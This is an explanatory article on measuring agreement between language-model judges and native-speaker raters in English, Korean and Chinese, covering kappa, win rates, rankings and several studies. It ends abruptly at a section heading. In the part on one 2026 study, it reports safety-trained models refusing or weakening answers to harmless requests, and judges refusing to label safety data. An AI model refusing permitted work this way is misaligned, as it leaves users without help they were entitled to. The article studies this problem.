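# How well language-model judges match native speakers in blind pairwise comparisons, and when their scores can be trusted

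## How blind pairwise tests work and how agreement is measured

Most requests to chatbots have no single correct answer. Two explanations of inflation can both be correct while one is far more useful to the person who asked. Developers who want to know which of two systems writes better answers therefore ask people to compare the answers. Because people are slow and expensive, developers increasingly use another language model, called a judge, to make the comparison. Whether a judge can replace people depends partly on which people it would replace. Awkward phrasing and the wrong level of politeness are easiest to notice in a language one grew up with, so it is most informative to compare the judge with native-speaker raters, who evaluate answers written in their first language.

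In a blind pairwise comparison, the usual method, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt without the models' names and picks the better one or calls a tie. The main alternative is direct scoring, in which the rater gives a single answer a mark, say from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that made language-model judges popular, compared both methods. Direct scores may miss small differences and are likely to drift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison avoids much of this, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, reaching 45 with ten systems.

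### From prompt to win rate

Suppose a Korean speaker asks for help with an apology to a customer. The testing platform sends the request to two systems and shows their replies side by side, randomly labeled A and B. The rater's verdict is A, B or a tie. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors submit their own prompts and see the names of the two models only after voting. Other studies fix the prompts in advance and recruit the raters.

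Suppose a tester collects 100 such verdicts on systems X and Y, and X wins 52, loses 30 and ties 18. If each tie counts as half a win, X's win rate is 61%. If ties are excluded, it is 63% (52 of 82). Both figures carry sampling error. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, accept a lead only if the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. In this example the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, so X's 61% win rate passes the threshold of roughly 59%.

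A language-model judge works from the same material. Han and Kim's prompt contains the user's request and the two responses, without system names, along with the question, "Which response better serves the user's request?" The judge writes a justification of at most three sentences and ends with a fixed line giving its verdict as A, B or a tie, which a program can read. The 2023 prompt from Zheng and colleagues is longer. It includes a list of qualities to weigh, such as accuracy, depth and creativity, and instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers.

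That last instruction isn't enough. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then the strongest judge, pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and it gave consistent results on only 65% of them. Testers therefore use an order swap, running each pair twice with the answers in opposite positions. If the judge picks the same system both times, that system wins. If it picks different systems, for instance because it chooses whichever answer comes first, the usual rule is to record a tie. Han and Kim also record a tie when either run ends in one. Another method needs half as many runs because it judges each pair once, in random order. Individual verdicts can still reflect a preference for a position, but in a large sample that preference benefits both systems equally.

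When a language-model judge sees each pair in both orders, a tie can mean either that it found the two answers equally good or that its choice changed with their order. When a person reads a pair once and calls a tie, they usually mean only that the answers seemed equally good. Model judges and people can therefore disagree about ties for reasons that have little to do with how good they think the answers are.

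"Blind" usually means that the rater does not know which model wrote which answer, but it can also mean that the rater has not seen the judge's verdict. The MT-Bench part of the 2023 study shows why the second meaning matters. Raters voted on anonymous answers, and whenever a vote differed from GPT-4's, the interface displayed GPT-4's reasoning and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said yes in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that a judge can help people judge better, but the raters could equally have been deferring to a fluent argument. Counting the changed votes would turn up to a third of the disagreements into agreements without any improvement in the judge, so a vote is a fair check only if the rater casts it before seeing the judge's verdict.

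### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. It is simple to read and easy to overrate, because two people who guessed at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa takes that part out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own proportions of A, B and tie but assigned those verdicts to pairs at random. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each verdict and adding the products gives this figure. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance.

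Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs. Each prefers A in 40 pairs, prefers B in 40 and calls 20 ties, and they agree on 76 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.63.

Now suppose A is the same system throughout and is much stronger than B. Both raters choose A 85% of the time, neither calls a tie, and they again agree on 76 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, so kappa falls to 0.015 / 0.255, or about 0.06. The raters both choose A on 73 pairs. Of the 15 pairs on which the first rater chooses B, the second also chooses B on 3. About 2 would be expected by chance, so once you know that A usually wins, one rater's verdict barely helps you predict the other's.

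This happens in practice. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which compares several judges with one another, warns that kappa can be low despite fairly high raw agreement when one model wins most of the pairs. Kappa also depends on how the tester labels the verdicts. If the second pair of raters had seen the systems in random positions, and the tester had recorded "left" and "right" instead of system names, each rater would have chosen left about half the time. Chance agreement would then be 0.5 and kappa 0.52, from the same decisions. Han and Kim compute kappa this way. Both values are valid, but the lower one measures agreement beyond what we would expect from raters who know only that one system is generally better, while the higher one measures agreement beyond a coin toss.

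*LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising inside chatbot answers, notes that large differences in how often judges call ties change both raw agreement and kappa. A methods review in radiology, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, says that kappa values cannot be compared reliably across studies because they depend on the number of categories and how common each one is. It is therefore useful to have raw agreement and kappa together, along with the share of ties.

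Researchers often describe kappa in words, usually with the scale from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* lists 0.01 to 0.20 as "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". On this scale, agreement is substantial in the first worked example and slight in the second. The bands are a convention, and *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses them, calls them arbitrary. Reaching 0.61 therefore doesn't in itself make a judge safe to use.

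### From single verdicts to a ranking

Both measures so far concern verdict-level agreement, which is whether the judge and people make the same choice on the same pair. Many developers care more about system-level agreement, which is whether the judge and people pick the same system as better overall, or rank a list of systems in the same order. Agreement can be high at either level and low at the other.

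Suppose people prefer X to Y in 60 of 100 pairs, with no ties, and a judge disagrees with them on 30. If 15 of those errors favour X and 15 favour Y, they cancel out, and the judge also gives X a win rate of 60%. If all 30 favour Y, the judge gives X a win rate of 30% and picks the wrong winner. Raw agreement is 70% in both cases. The overall result depends on whether the errors favour one side more than the other, and collecting more verdicts from the same judge will not correct that imbalance.

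The standard way to rank more than two systems from pairwise results is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a positive strength and sets the probability that X beats Y at X's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so a system of strength 2 should beat one of strength 1 in two comparisons out of three. A program then finds the strengths that best fit the observed results, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side. Unlike a plain average of win rates, this method gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. Early on, Chatbot Arena used Elo ratings, familiar from chess, for the same purpose; the June 2023 table in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) drew on 42,000 anonymous votes.

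Kendall's tau then compares the judge's ranking with the human one. It is the number of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so tau is 0.89 if the rankings differ on 2 of them and 0.67 if they differ on 6. With so few systems, each additional swapped pair lowers tau by about 0.06, so small differences in tau mean little.

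Tau also depends on which systems are ranked. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a reported tau of 0.89 between judge-based and human rankings of 75 search systems, where judges rated how relevant documents were to a query. Some of the systems were so poor that any method would have ranked them last. Without the bottom 15, tau was 0.84, which means that the judge and people disagreed about the order of about 8% of system pairs. Tau can be high even when single verdicts are quite unreliable. *Judging the Judges* (2025), also on search, compared many judging methods and found that most ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with tau generally above 0.85, although their kappa on individual labels varied widely.

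### People as the yardstick

Readers disagree with each other, so no judge can match all of them. A judge's agreement with people is therefore usually compared with human–human agreement, which is how often two people give the same verdict on the same pair. For example, *DeepSurvey* (2026) used a judge to evaluate machine-written literature surveys and reported a kappa of 0.65 between the judge and human experts. That looks good because the kappa between one expert and another was only slightly higher, at 0.70.

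Zheng and colleagues explain that a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with one another without necessarily being more discerning than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B on one comparison. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human–human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or two thirds. A judge that reliably sides with the majority will therefore score above human–human agreement. A stricter comparison uses the majority vote as the ceiling, though some critics object to pooling votes because it treats real differences of taste as noise.

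### The 2023 study

Zheng and colleagues used two datasets. The first, MT-Bench, consists of 80 purpose-written questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and each with a follow-up question. Six models answered them, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training. Fifty-eight people compared the answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers counted them as experts because most were graduate students, not because of their first language. The second dataset was a sample of 3,000 votes on single-turn exchanges from Chatbot Arena.

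The table shows the raw agreement. In the middle column, a pair counts as a tie if the judge's choice changed when the order was reversed. The right-hand column excludes all ties.

| Who is compared | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, MT-Bench, first question | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, MT-Bench, first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an expert, MT-Bench, follow-up | 66% | 85% |
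| Two experts, MT-Bench, follow-up | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena voter | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and an Arena voter | 54% | 83% |
| Claude and an Arena voter | 53% | 84% |

The study's best-known claim is that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. This claim is based on the right-hand column, which excludes ties and so covers fewer cases. On the first MT-Bench question, removing ties cut the GPT-4 comparison from 1,343 votes to 859. It also makes the judges look more alike than they were. On the Arena data, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 and Claude by at least ten points with ties included but by only three or four without them, because the pairs on which the weaker judges failed to settle on an answer had dropped out.

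Zheng and colleagues put chance agreement at one third with three possible verdicts and one half with two. On that basis, GPT-4's 66% agreement with experts on the first question corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.49, and the experts' 63% agreement with each other to 0.45. Without ties, the kappas rise to 0.70 and 0.62. Under either count, GPT-4 agrees with experts at least as well as they agree with each other, but the agreement is well short of unanimous once chance is taken into account. The ceiling is the rate at which the majority of experts agreed with a single expert, which was 90% without ties, five points above GPT-4.

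The choice of systems also raised agreement. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were very unequal. Many of the pairs were unequal because the systems ranged from GPT-4 to an untuned base model. Developers who compare two versions of the same product can expect agreement closer to 70%.

Newer judges have not changed these numbers much. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including models from early 2026, against the MT-Bench human votes. Raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance, but chance alone can't explain it, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 if chance agreement is one half and 0.78 if it is one third. Ties probably explain most of the rest. Their raw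 figure excludes pairs that people called ties, but their kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies raw agreement of about 65% with ties included, almost the same as GPT-4's in 2023.

The 2023 study also gave names to the ways in which judges go wrong:

- *Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of where it stands. On the same test of similar answers where GPT-4 was consistent 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 managed 46% and Claude 24%.
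- *Verbosity bias* is a preference for longer answers. The researchers padded 23 answers by rewording the items of a list and adding the reworded versions to it. GPT-3.5 and Claude each rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%.
- *Self-enhancement bias*, or self-preference, is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did and Claude 25% higher, but the data were too thin to settle whether this was bias.

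Judges also marked maths badly, even when they could solve the problem themselves. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it first wrote its own solution and used it as a reference. Some of these findings are out of date. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length in their 21 judges, though several still clearly favoured one position.

The 2023 study's evaluation was in English, so it does not show that language-model judges are reliable in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), which surveys 33 later papers, notes that the evaluation was in English. It describes researchers who translated MT-Bench into Arabic, used the same kind of judge and relied on the English result as proof that the judge worked.

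### Agreement varies by task

Even within English, agreement between models and people varies by task. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already labelled or scored, and had 11 models label or score the same items. For GPT-4o, one of the best models, kappa ranged from 0.84 on a test of instruction following to −0.24 on ratings of conversation safety. Its average across the labelled datasets was 0.28, the same as that of the open model Llama-3.1-70B.

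Some tasks are hard for people too, so Bavaresco and colleagues estimated a human ceiling where they could, from how well individual raters agreed with the pooled judgement. On the safety ratings, even the ceiling was only 0.27. On Persona Chat, a set of casual dialogues, the ceiling was 0.88, but GPT-4o reached only 0.24. On QAGS, which concerns the factual consistency of summaries, GPT-4o came within 0.02 of the ceiling. How hard a task is for people is evidently a poor guide to where a judge will fail. The researchers partly attributed the low safety scores to the models' guardrails, which can lead a model to refuse or to explain instead of giving a label.

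Bavaresco and colleagues also found that, on graded tasks, every model's scores correlated more closely with non-experts' scores than with experts'. Every model also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is what a judge comparing chatbots normally has to assess. They concluded that users should check a judge against human judgements on their own task before relying on it. Their datasets contain labels and scores rather than choices between two chatbot answers, and are in English except for the translation data, so the results don't show how much further agreement shifts when the raters and the answers are Korean or Chinese.

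## English, Korean and Chinese raters against GPT-5-mini

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's judgments with those of native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese. The comparison was a side check in a study of whether safety training makes a model's answers less helpful in some languages than in others. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes refuse harmless ones too, or answer them less fully. If that happens more often in Korean than in English, Korean speakers get less helpful answers for the same protection.

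To measure the lost helpfulness, the researchers compared each of four open models with a copy of itself that no longer refuses. A model that writes poor Korean will do so in both versions, so the difference between the two answers should come from the safety training. The 300 prompts in each language sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A language model translated them from English. GPT-5-mini compared the two answers to each prompt, and the copy's win rate is the measure of the loss.

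With Google's Gemma-3, the copy's win rate was 17.5% in English and 37.6% in Korean. Averaged over five languages other than English, the win rate was 19 points higher than in English for Gemma-3 and 11 points higher for Qwen2.5, but differed by less than 1 point for Llama-3.3. For Qwen3 it was 10 points lower, which the researchers attribute to safety training that often fails to take effect outside English.

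These figures depend on GPT-5-mini's judgments. If it reads Korean less well than English, or favours one kind of answer in only one language, part of the gap could come from its errors. The researchers therefore asked three people to judge some of the same pairs.

### The judge and the raters

The researchers chose GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for its low cost. It reads the prompt and both answers, writes an explanation of up to 100 words in English, and ends with one of five verdicts: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. The researchers then convert both verdicts to numbers and average them, rather than recording a tie whenever the two runs disagree.

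The judge's instructions are to prefer the answer that provides more of what the user asked for, to give no credit for a refusal, and not to reward or penalize "writing style or language choice" as long as the content is helpful. The last rule excludes some of what native speakers are best at noticing. For example, a Korean answer with the right information loses nothing for being stiff or oddly polite.

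Each language had one rater, a volunteer who had annotated language data before. The raters saw the same prompts and answers as the judge, with the answers labelled only A and B, but not its verdicts. They chose A, B or a tie, which meant they could not tell which answer was better.

Yoon and colleagues do not say whether the raters also received the judge's instructions, which included disregarding safety policy. This would matter most for refusals. In one example, Llama-3.3 refused to discuss homemade explosives in past conflicts, while the copy gave a list with brief notes. The judge identified several mistakes in the list but still rated it significantly better. A rater without the instruction about safety policy might have preferred the refusal.

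The human check covers about 100 of the 1,200 pairs that GPT-5-mini judged in each language. The researchers do not explain how they picked these pairs, but they say they left out a few that were inherently ambiguous. If they started with exactly 100 per language, they dropped two English pairs, two Korean and four Chinese. Counting all of these as disagreements between the judge and the rater would lower raw agreement by at most about three percentage points.

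### Agreement in each language

The table shows the results. The researchers report the first five rows, and the last three follow from them by simple arithmetic.

| | English | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Raw agreement | 0.776 | 0.765 | 0.771 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.657 | 0.627 | 0.646 |
| Pairs on which neither side called a tie | 57 | 74 | 67 |
| Same winner | 53 (93.0%) | 65 (87.8%) | 60 (89.6%) |
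| Opposite winners | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Both called a tie | 23 | 10 | 14 |
| Only one side called a tie | 18 | 14 | 15 |

The judge matched the English rater on 76 pairs, the Korean rater on 75 and the Chinese rater on 74. Yoon and colleagues describe all three kappas as substantial on the Landis and Koch scale. On McHugh's stricter scale, which *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* presents alongside Landis and Koch's, a kappa from 0.60 to 0.79 is moderate.

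These numbers look better than those for GPT-4 in 2023, which agreed with experts on 66% of MT-Bench pairs with ties included and 85% without. But the pairs are different, and some of the new ones are easy. When one system refuses a harmless request and the other answers it, most readers will pick the answer. Across the study's data, the safety-trained models refused about 9% of the prompts in English, 10% in Korean and 13% in Chinese, while the copies refused about 2% in each language. If the human check had the same mix and everyone agreed on the refusals, those pairs would raise raw agreement by only two or three points.

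The rest of the improvement could come from the judge, the choice of pairs, the individual raters or the way the researchers compared five-point verdicts with three-way ones. Norman and colleagues found that judges from early 2026 agreed with the original MT-Bench votes about as well as GPT-4 had, so a much better judge is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Does agreement drop outside English?

Yoon and colleagues conclude that agreement does not drop for the non-English languages. The observed drops in kappa are small, at 0.030 for Korean and 0.011 for Chinese, but with fewer than 100 pairs per language, chance could hide a much larger drop.

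*Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, a study of hearing tests in infants, gives a convenient approximation for the standard error of kappa:

standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / number of pairs) / (1 − chance agreement)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The English figures of 0.776 for raw agreement and 0.657 for kappa imply chance agreement of about 0.35. The square root comes to 0.042, and dividing it by 0.65 gives a standard error of 0.064. The interval is therefore about 0.13 either side of 0.657. The same calculation gives almost the same margin for the other two languages:

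| Language | Kappa | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.657 | 0.064 | 0.53 to 0.78 |
| Korean | 0.627 | 0.068 | 0.49 to 0.76 |
| Chinese | 0.646 | 0.066 | 0.52 to 0.78 |

All three intervals extend below 0.61, where the "substantial" band begins. An earlier round of the check had only 45 pairs per language, which would have given a margin of about 0.19.

The difference between two languages' kappas is more uncertain than either kappa alone, because both estimates could be off. The standard error of the difference between English and Korean is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 0.094, which gives a margin of 0.18. The true kappa in Korean could be anywhere from 0.15 higher than in English to 0.21 lower. For example, true kappas of 0.72 in English and 0.52 in Korean would be compatible with the results. For Chinese, the largest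 compatible drop from English is 0.19.

The real margins are probably a little wider still, because the formula treats chance agreement as known and every pair as independent. Four models answered each prompt, so some pairs may share a prompt.

A drop of 0.2 in kappa would matter because it would take a judge from about the level in this study to the 0.40s, where it would often contradict the people it was supposed to replace. The study would need about 330 pairs in each language to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 0.1. The evidence so far is consistent with equal agreement in the three languages, but it is too limited to establish it.

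The comparison also has only one rater per language, so it can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the person. More pairs from the same three people would not fix this. The English and Korean raters differ in taste, patience and how readily they call a tie, as well as in language. If the Korean rater favored long lists, as the judge does, agreement in Korean would look high even if most Korean speakers disagreed with the judge. An English rater with unusual preferences would lower agreement in English and could hide a real drop in another language.

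There is also no measure of agreement between human raters in the same language, so we can't tell whether a kappa of 0.63 is close to what two Korean speakers would reach on these pairs. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend having at least three people label between 50 and 100 items before a judge replaces them. The researcher can then leave out one person at a time and check whether the judge's labels or that person's are closer to the others' labels. Yoon's team had enough pairs in each language for this test but only one rater per language.

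The closest outside comparison comes from the same work by Calderon and colleagues, who report that three experts comparing MT-Bench answers in English gave the same three-way verdict 66% of the time. Their Fleiss's kappa, a version of the measure that handles more than two raters, was 0.49. GPT-5-mini's agreement with each of the three native speakers is higher. However, the experts judged different questions and answers, and agreement depends heavily on how close the answers are. The comparison suggests that GPT-5-mini's agreement is respectable for this kind of task, but it doesn't show that the judge matches a second Korean or Chinese reader.

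### Ties and opposite winners

Raw agreement is nearly identical across the languages, but the share of ties differs. Ties made up 33% of the judge's and rater's combined verdicts in English, 22% in Chinese and 17% in Korean. Shared ties account for 23 of the 76 agreements in English but only 10 of the 75 in Korean.

The raters and GPT-5-mini picked opposite winners on 4 English pairs, 7 Chinese and 9 Korean. Among pairs on which both chose a winner, agreement was highest in English, about five points above Korean and three above Chinese. The samples are again too small for a firm conclusion. The 95% interval for the difference between English and Korean runs from about −5 to +15 points. Still, this part of the data gives the least support to the claim of no drop.

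Yoon and colleagues put more weight on the fact that the judge and the raters usually chose the same winner. Their appendix shows that in 20 of the 67 disagreements across the three languages, one side preferred the safety-trained model and the other preferred the copy. Such pairs made up 30% of all disagreements and 39% of those in Korean, which contradicts their statement in the main text that the disagreement is "confined to the tie boundary".

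In the remaining 47 disagreements, either the judge or the raters called a tie while the other chose a winner. Both called a tie on another 47 pairs, so they agreed on half of the 94 pairs where at least one of them called a tie. The appendix describes the 47 disagreements as cases where "both sides agree on the winning direction" and differ only over whether the gap is wide enough to count.

The published verdicts are not enough to support that description. A rater who called a tie declared the two answers indistinguishable, so there is no preference for the judge to match. If the judge called the tie, it may have leaned slightly one way in its five-point verdicts or picked opposite sides in the two runs. The researchers could look up those verdicts, but they report neither the verdicts nor how many of the 47 ties came from the judge. It is reasonable to guess that many of these disagreements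 are mild. But if the underlying preferences in the 47 ties matched only half the time, about 44 pairs would have opposite preferences instead of 20.

A related gap affects every figure in the first table. To compare the judge with the raters, the researchers had to reduce its five possible verdicts to three, and they do not explain how. The results differ depending on whether a slight preference counts as a win, as a significant one does, or as a tie.

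In the study's example of a close pair, the prompt asked how to test security cameras. Qwen2.5 gave ten steps and the copy gave fourteen. The judge rated both accurate but the copy slightly better because it covered more. A person could easily call that a tie, and would then disagree with the judge under the first rule but agree under the second.

The order swap complicates the conversion further, because each pair has two five-point verdicts. If the judge finds B slightly better in one order and calls a tie in the other, the average falls between the two, and the researchers have to decide whether to record a tie or a win for B. A rule that records more ties will also tend to leave fewer opposite winners, so the figures of 88% to 93% depend on this choice as well. The researchers could settle the matter by publishing the rule and the agreement under the alternatives.

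### What the disagreements could do to the language gap

The study's main finding is that the copy's overall win rate is higher in some languages than in English. The judge's errors would distort that finding only if they favoured the copy more in some languages than in others.

The published counts put an upper limit on the size of this effect. If a tie counts as half a win, each pair on which the judge and the rater chose opposite winners shifts the win rate by one full comparison, and each pair on which only one of them called a tie shifts it by half. If every Korean disagreement went in the copy's favour, the judge's Korean win rate for the copy would be 16 points higher than the rater's. The maximum is 13 points in English and 15 in Chinese. The gap between Korean and English was 20 points for Gemma-3 and 12 for Qwen2.5.

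The judge's errors are unlikely to all favour the same system, so the actual imbalance is probably far smaller. But Yoon and colleagues do not report which system the judge favoured when it disagreed with a rater. They could have calculated the copy's win rate twice for each language, once from the rater's verdicts and once from the judge's verdicts on the same pairs. That comparison would have tested their main finding more directly than kappa does, and it would have required no extra human labour.

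### A second judge and back-translation

The researchers also ran several robustness checks, using much larger samples than the one rated by humans. In the first, they gave 1,800 pairs to GPT-5.2, a second and stronger judge. The figures below are the win rates of the safety-trained models, so a lower number means a greater loss from safety training.

| Language | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Gap to English, GPT-5-mini | Gap to English, GPT-5.2 |
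|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.4% | 68.7% | – | – |
| Chinese | 64.2% | 64.7% | 4.2 points | 4.0 points |
| Thai | 58.8% | 60.8% | 9.6 points | 7.9 points |
| Korean | 55.7% | 58.2% | 12.7 points | 10.5 points |

Both judges put the four languages in the same order, and their win rates never differ by more than 2.5 points. The researchers call the gap "fully preserved", which is a slight overstatement because the gap is about a sixth smaller with GPT-5.2 for both Korean and Thai. The check does show that the result isn't a quirk of one small model. But because it only compares automatic scores, it can't reveal mistakes that both judges share, and two models from one company may well share some. A native speaker could still disagree with both.

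GPT-5-mini may understand English better than other languages, so the researchers also used Google's translation service to translate 2,700 pairs of Chinese, Korean and Thai answers into English and had GPT-5-mini judge them again. The overall win rate of the safety-trained models changed only from 58.7% to 58.1%. It rose by about one point in Korean and fell by one or two in Chinese and Thai. For individual pairs, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.78.

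If GPT-5-mini often misread Korean, translating the answers should have changed the totals more than this, so the result is indirect evidence that the judge can follow the content of answers in all three languages. Scores for individual pairs were less stable. A correlation of 0.78 means one set of scores accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other. Translation errors and the judge's own inconsistency may each explain some of the rest. Judging the untranslated answers a second time would have helped to separate the two.

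Back-translation can't show whether Korean readers would agree with the scores. Translation software tends to remove awkward phrasing and the wrong level of politeness, and the judge has instructions to ignore style. A judge that misses such faults in Korean will also miss them in English, so its scores in the two languages will match.

In a separate check, native speakers rated 50 translated prompts in each of Korean and Chinese for naturalness and faithfulness to the English. On a scale of 1 to 5, the Korean prompts averaged 4.38 for naturalness and 4.76 for faithfulness, and the Chinese prompts averaged 4.32 and 4.78. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to have caused the language gap. However, these ratings don't measure how well the judge chooses between answers. The prompts were also written in English, whereas visitors to a public arena bring their own, so the Korean and Chinese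 raters never judged answers to prompts that were first written in their own language.

The main text also lists a check called same-language judging, but the appendices contain no separate result for it.

### Length and ordinary prompts

The last concern is that the judge may reward longer answers. Yoon and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those pairs in which the copy's answer was between 0.67 and 1.5 times as long as the original model's, about two thirds of the total. The average gap between English and the other languages shrank by around 30%, from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

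The researchers stress, correctly, that outside English the copies of these two models did not write systematically longer answers than the originals. But the gap is measured against English, where the copies wrote much less. In English, the typical answer from Gemma-3's copy was 0.71 times as long as the original's, while in the other languages the ratio was between 0.94 and 1.07. For Qwen2.5, it was 0.81 in English and between 0.86 and 0.94 elsewhere. A judge biased toward longer answers would penalize the copies most in English, which would make the loss of helpfulness look greater in every other language.

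The matching is also loose, since it allows a ratio of 0.71, so length could account for more than 30% of the gap. We can't tell from the comparison whether this part of the gap is an error, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. The researchers link the effect to informativeness. However, they do not break down the human results for pairs of unequal length. They would need those verdicts to find out whether native speakers value the extra material as much as the judge does.

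Another experiment makes a general bias in the judge less likely. The researchers repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary requests unrelated to safety, using the same judge and instructions. The average gap between English and the other languages fell from 10.9 points to −0.1 for Qwen2.5, and from 19.3 to 6.2 for Gemma-3. If GPT-5-mini simply favoured the copies whenever it read a language other than English, the gaps should have stayed about as large.

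The judge could still have a narrower bias, such as tolerating cautious answers to sensitive questions more in one language than in another. Only the human check includes readers' judgments of such answers, and it has one reader per language.

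## Other tests with Korean and Chinese speakers

Yoon and colleagues had one reader per language and used translated prompts. Other researchers have tested judges against larger groups of Korean and Chinese speakers, or on material that requires more knowledge of the language. Agreement in these tests ranges from below chance to almost 90%, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose the pairs.

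### Korean scores turned into pairs

In 2024, most Korean tests of long answers were translations or imitations of MT-Bench and left out Korean culture. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) wrote 90 Korean instructions on subjects such as food, dialects, history and politics, and collected answers from 31 models. Fifteen native Korean speakers, including five of the paper's authors, scored the answers from 1 to 5. They used a reference answer that counted as a 5 and criteria that included cultural accuracy and the use of honorifics. Two people scored each answer, so the resulting dataset, KUDGE, contains 5,012 scores for 2,506 answers.

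The two people gave the same score 52% of the time and differed by one point another 31% of the time. The researchers averaged these scores and excluded answers on which the two people differed by more than one point.

The raters scored each answer on its own rather than comparing two side by side. Son and colleagues later built 818 pairs from those scores, matching an answer that scored above 3 with another model's answer that scored 2 or less. Averaged scores move in half points, so the two answers in a pair are at least 1.5 points apart, which rules out ties and close calls. The table shows how often some of the judges picked the higher-scoring answer, and how often their direct scores came within half a point of the human average.

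| Judge | Right choice on pairs | Direct score within half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 87.4% | 58.9% |
| HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model | 85.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.1% | 30.0% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 30.9% |

The pairs were easy enough that Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly on 82% of them, even though it did no better than random guessing when it scored single answers. The pairwise results therefore show that judges could tell a good Korean answer from a poor one, but not how well they would choose between two good answers. In English, GPT-4's agreement with people fell to about 70% on pairs of that kind.

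### Why English judging skill carried over

To find out what makes a model a good judge of Korean, Son and colleagues also compared the KUDGE results with models' scores on RewardBench, an English test of judges, and KMMLU, a Korean multiple-choice exam. RewardBench scores explained 81% of the variation between models in pairwise accuracy, while KMMLU scores explained 65%. For direct scoring, the figures were closer, at 72% and 68%.

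Large models tend to do well on every test, which alone could produce these relationships. The researchers therefore combined several Korean benchmarks into one measure of Korean ability, then removed the part of each measure that model size predicts. After this adjustment, English judging skill still predicted accuracy on the pairs, with a coefficient of 0.26, compared with 0.02 for Korean ability.

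Their explanation is that much of judging doesn't depend on the language. A judge has to work out what the user asked for, check the answer against it and weigh faults against each other. A model that learns to do this in English can apply it to Korean. Results from Prometheus 2, a judge trained mainly on English evaluations, fit this explanation. On Korean direct scoring, its larger version was right 46% of the time, compared with 23% for the model it was built from, although both failed to produce a usable score in about a fifth of cases.

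The regression may be too weak to rely on. Its fit statistics match a calculation with two predictors and only eight models, and a fit of that size would not be significant overall at the 5% level. Some of RewardBench's advantage may come from its format, since it asks a judge to choose the better of two answers, as KUDGE's pairs do, while KMMLU is an exam. Judging pairs so far apart in quality may also not require much Korean.

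Another part of the same study suggests the opposite. The researchers gave judges a correct and an incorrect solution to each science or geography question, in Korean and in English translation. On the easier questions, all four large open models they tested did better in English, by 3 to 12 points.

### Errors the judges missed

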